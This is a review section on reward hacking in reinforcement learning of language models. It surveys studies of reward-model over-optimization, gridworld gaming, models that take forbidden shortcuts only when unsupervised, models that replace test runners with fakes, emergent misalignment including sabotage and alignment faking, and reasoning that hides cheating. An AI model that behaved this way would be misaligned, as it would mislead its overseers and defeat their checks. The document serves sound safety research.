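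### Fitness-seekers

"Maximizing reward" is ambiguous even for a model that cares about its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that pursue reward or something closely related to it, and distinguishes several aims that could do equally well in training. A model might want a high total reward for the episode, care only about the return that reinforces its current action, or want developers to deploy it even if that means getting less reward.

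In most RL on language models, the first two aims lead to the same behavior, because a single undiscounted score at the end reinforces every action equally. They can lead to different behavior when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose an agent can earn 1 now or 3 two steps later, with a discount factor of 0.5. The later reward adds only 0.75 to the return for the current action, so an agent that aims to maximize that return takes the 1, while one that aims to maximize the episode's total reward waits for the 3.

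The difference could matter for safety, since an agent that cares about only one action has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions on a long plan to seize power. An agent that wants to be deployed is harder to detect. Redwood proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed environment. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, but one that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well because it knows the developers are watching.

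These tests work only if the model believes the offer. If developers keep training against the models they catch, they may end up with models that distrust the tests or want deployment. Redwood argues mostly from idealized cases and expects real models to have more mixed motives.

### Wording that a learner can use

The safest habit is to say which part of the system does what.

| Common wording | More precise wording |
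|---|---|
| RL agents maximize reward | The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return |
| The Q-learning agent maximizes reward | The agent picks the action with the highest estimated return |
| The model got a reward for lying | The grader scored a lie highly, so training made similar lies more likely |
| The model wants reward | The model changes its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change |
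| The model reward-hacked | The model edited the tests |

The fourth replacement needs evidence like that of Højmark and colleagues, because a high score and a mention of reward in the model's reasoning are both ambiguous. The last row just names the action. Ariana Azarbal's *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) points out that people use the term both for training that reinforces bad behavior that scores well and for a model cheating on its current task. Either can happen without the other, and they need different remedies.

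Ringer suggests trying to restate any argument about RL without the word "reward". For example, people sometimes say that RLHF makes models deceptive because deceiving raters gets them more reward. Without the word, the argument is that raters sometimes approve of misleading answers, and RLHF makes answers like those more common. This version doesn't require the model to know that raters exist. A model that also acts on its beliefs about raters is more worrying, because it could mislead them in ways that training has never reinforced.

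## What the primers offer to the study of reward hacking

The older primers spend little time on rewards that go wrong. Sutton and Barto's section on reward design warns that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to get reward. It describes design as trial and error, in which the designer adjusts the reward if the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. This works only if the designer notices that the agent has learned the wrong thing. Hahsler's *Reward Engineering*, a set of university slides, starts from this section. O'Reilly's *16. Rewards*, a short chapter in a deep RL textbook, lists a reward's scale, frequency and potential for exploitation among the points to consider when designing it.

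Spinning Up covers reward hacking only through its reading list, mainly *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which includes it as one of five problems, along with side effects. *13.10 Social Impact*, part of a general AI textbook, illustrates side effects with a delivery robot that has to be quick and might spill coffee or run over a cat. Newer primers cover reward hacking more fully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), for example, has a section on it and recommends checking the final system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

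Most learners first meet reward hacking through the example of a boat race. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing. The agent found a place where the targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of completing the race. A reader of any older primer can explain why. Circling had a higher return than racing, so the algorithm correctly found the better policy for the wrong reward. The reader can also see that the obvious fix, giving points only for finishing, might make the reward too sparse for a new agent to learn from.

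### Over-optimizing a reward model

The score in CoastRunners was exact but measured the wrong thing. A reward model adds another problem, because it only estimates what people prefer. *Over-optimization* means continuing to push its score up after the answers themselves have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard early measurement of this effect.

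Human judgments were too expensive for this experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score. They used two methods, PPO and *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

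The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 60,000 answers would lower the gold score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested values up to 60,000.

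Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from the same selection effect that makes Q-learning overestimate values. If the proxy's errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is only about 1 point above average in true quality. But under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would still rise, though more slowly. For it to fall, the proxy has to make worse errors on the unusual answers that optimization finds.

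Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores. A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. The experiment also can't show where people would disagree with the gold model.

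Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 10,000, the limit stops rising once K reaches about 10. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 11%. The experiments fit the predicted pattern well, but they used best-of-n and a related reweighting method rather than RL.

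### What each reward model pays for

The gold score doesn't always fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models with RL and a KL penalty, and the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. Even so, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward came without a matching gain in gold score.

The experiment used two equally accurate proxies, one built from Qwen and one from Llama, and neither could check facts. The table shows how the trained models handled ordinary factual questions and how often they invented details about nonexistent studies, laws or towns.

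| Model | Proxy used in RL | Correct | Unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident, specific claims, so the models trained on it made things up. The Llama proxy scored answers higher when they looked diligent, so its models explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. Sycophancy barely changed. Neither proxy lowered or raised the score for agreeing with a user's mistake, so agreeing had no advantage for RL to reinforce. A learner who understands advantages can follow these explanations, but could not have predicted which habit each proxy would produce without testing what it rewards.

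Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the proxy score with the gold score on some answers and penalizing the model when the proxy score was much higher. Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones when the expected penalty was held constant.

### The boat race as a text game

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text games. These gridworlds, small grids from 2017 by Leike and colleagues, include the original off-switch and whisky tests. Several of the games have both an observed reward, which is used in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The language model's prompt included the grid, the model's symbol and the four possible moves, but not the goal.

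Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with GRPO, using groups of four episodes. These are approximate results for the two larger sizes:

| Game | Model size | Observed, before RL | Hidden, before RL | Observed, after RL | Hidden, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
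| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |

The third row describes two of three training runs, since the other stalled. The hidden reward rose in all four rows of Çağatan and Zhao's own figures, although they write that RL failed to improve it. The clearer finding is that the observed reward rose much more, opening a gap between the two that hardly existed before.

In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction around a small track. The trained models stepped on and off an arrow until the episode ended. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward immediately, so it settles on a strategy before trying the alternatives, whereas an untrained network tries many things because it moves at random.

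GRPO's arithmetic shows how a model gets locked into a strategy. Suppose three episodes wander and earn −30, −32 and −35. The fourth finds the back-and-forth trick late and earns 10, so it gets an advantage of +1.72 and the others get negative ones. Soon most episodes use the trick. If three of them earn 22 and one tries a lap, makes mistakes and earns 10, the lap gets an advantage of −1.73. Once all four earn the same, every advantage is zero, and nothing pushes the model toward a different strategy.

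The obvious remedies failed. Giving separate credit to each step didn't help, because the model never took the better steps. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut, and showing the model more of its own history made no difference. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the exploits, while a larger one made the output incoherent. This fits what the primers teach about entropy, since choosing words at random is a poor way to explore different routes.

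But exploration is only part of the explanation. In Leike's original Boat Race, each arrow gives 3 points and each step subtracts 1. A lap has eight steps and four arrows, so it scores 4, or half a point per step. Stepping onto an arrow and back scores 1 in two steps, which is the same rate, so a model that discovered perfect laps would have no reason to prefer them. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any of this training. Its observed reward was 24, barely above the 22 of the models that went back and forth, while its hidden reward was 48.

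Absent Supervisor is more worrying. A supervisor is present half the time, and a model that takes a shortcut across a forbidden square then loses 30 points. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. Reaching the goal earns 50, so a model that always took the shortcut would have a hidden reward below 20. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25, so it must sometimes have gone the long way. Its observed reward was 15 points higher than its hidden reward, which is what we would expect if it took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. The larger model therefore seems to have learned to avoid the shortcut only when supervised, although its training hadn't fully converged. More exploration wouldn't fix this, because that policy earns the most observed reward.

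The prompt didn't state the goal, which makes some of these results harder to interpret as gaming. Çağatan and Zhao also tested a different Qwen model, which they hadn't trained, and its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 when they told it to complete laps. That was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.

### Reasoning models before and after RL

The gridworld study trained and tested models on the same games. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked whether ordinary reasoning training makes models more likely to game tasks they meet afterward. They built eight settings, three with coding and five without. For example:

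- In a programming task, one of the tests expects a wrong output, and the model games the task by passing every test anyway.
- In a data entry task, one file that should describe an article is empty, and the model games the task by inventing a summary that passes a loose format check.
- In a customer service task, the model shares a link for rating its work. It games the task if it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones.

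The study compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, where developers had trained the second model from the first. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

The primers explain the coding result fairly well. When honest attempts fail, an answer that special-cases the tests gets a large advantage, so RL reinforces it. But it isn't clear that this happened, because the developers haven't published the training episodes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't say how much of the increase comes from exploits that RL reinforced and how much from a general style of reasoning.

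The comparison has other limits. The OLMo pair, which showed the smallest increase, differs by DPO as well as RL, and its first model had already been trained on other models' reasoning. Some of the weaker models couldn't get far enough in the data entry task to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to cheat. The programming task is also ambiguous, because a model may write code to satisfy a wrong test if it interprets the request that way. Explicit instructions not to use the exploit reduced gaming in nearly every model tested, but they had the least effect in the coding settings.

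The customer service result is the hardest to explain using the primers. On a simple reading of the policy gradient, training on mathematics and code shouldn't change how a model treats an angry customer.

### How a habit spreads

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update for one state can change behavior in others. Sutton and Barto call this generalization and mostly present it as useful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), from November, shows the effect in a small simulation of RLVR. When the policy learned each prompt separately, it always hacked less than its starting model. When all prompts shared parameters, the hacking rate ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the setup. Sharing parameters can therefore suppress hacking or spread it. A KL penalty didn't reliably help, and in one case it removed this suppression and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

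The primers don't cover which behaviors will spread. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), made this question prominent. They told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's RL training. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow habit to broadly bad behavior *emergent misalignment*.

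Three groups have since tried similar experiments on open models, with mixed results:

| Study | Models | How they found the cheats | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Prompt or documents | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt or documents | Inconsistent |
| *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Trial and error | Almost none |
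| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, with or without documents | Clear |

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, includes a test in which the model can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Two runs of the same small Olmo model, differing only in the seed, framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. But on a set of questions about its values, the same model gave misaligned answers less than 8% of the time. The researchers also found that the original graders had counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment, so they used a stricter grader.

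The models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned to cheat in very inventive ways. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the test-running program with a fake one that always reported success. On new tasks, though, it often tried one exploit and gave up, and tests found almost no sabotage or similar behavior. Supervised training on insecure code did make both models broadly misaligned, so they aren't immune to it. The researchers suggest that varied exploits may have taught the models separate tricks instead of a general character, but admit that this is hard to distinguish from too little training.

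Narrower kinds of spread also depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used other exploits more often even when nobody asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a model could also pick up exploits by training on another model's answers, and that in several cases exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them through RL.

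### What pretraining contributes

The strongest evidence that reward alone can't explain these results comes from Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B programming problems with incorrect tests and trained it until it cheated almost every time, and it became broadly misaligned. They then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating counted as aligned behavior in this case. The model again learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, had also worked for MacDiarmid's group, though Golechha's group saw no clear benefit.

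The two runs look almost identical to a reader of Spinning Up, because they had the same algorithm, tasks and reward, and ended with nearly the same rate of cheating. But cheating had a different meaning in the text the model saw in each run. A likely explanation is that pretraining had taught the model to associate cheating with bad characters, so learning to cheat made it act more like one in other ways. The CoastRunners agent had no such associations because it wasn't trained on text.

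Jose and Stastny tested this by changing the model's training documents. When they trained it on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical views, and then taught it to hack, it adopted those views. But documents describing reward hacking as acceptable, which were meant to reduce misalignment after RL, increased it, even though the model's answers in conversation agreed with the documents and defended them when challenged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with these documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

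A learner who trains a small network from scratch as a first experiment can see how an exploit develops, but can't tell whether the exploit will change the model's character.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The agents in the older primers produce no written reasoning, so learners judge them by scores and videos. Language models write out their reasoning, which can show that a score is misleading. In the text version of the off-switch game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden reward of 41, apparently because it didn't resist shutdown. In its reasoning, it misread the interruption square, marked "I", as an item to collect, and took the shutdown to mean that it must have picked the item up.

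A model's reasoning can also be misleading. GPT-OSS-120b usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating, but Kimi K2.5 cheated without announcing it. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues, an Olmo model wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often with a KL penalty than without one.

The primers suggest a possible reason. The penalty applies to every token that would have been unlikely before RL. A cheat may need only one unusual line of code, while several paragraphs about cheating would contain many unusual tokens. Keeping the old honest-sounding reasoning and changing only the final code could therefore earn the reward with the smallest penalty. This explanation is speculative, and so is the effect itself, since Golechha's group compared only a few runs and doesn't claim to have established it.

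Models that write more about cheating may not be thinking about it more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mentioned flaws in their tasks more often after RL, but couldn't tell whether the models were also thinking about the flaws more. Methods that change a model's beliefs, like the one Højmark and colleagues used, can test this more directly than reading its output can.

A learner can practice with the published transcripts from Golechha's study. It helps to decide whether the submitted code cheats before reading the reasoning to see whether it mentions cheating. The informative cases are those where the model cheats without saying so, or talks about cheating and then solves the problem honestly.
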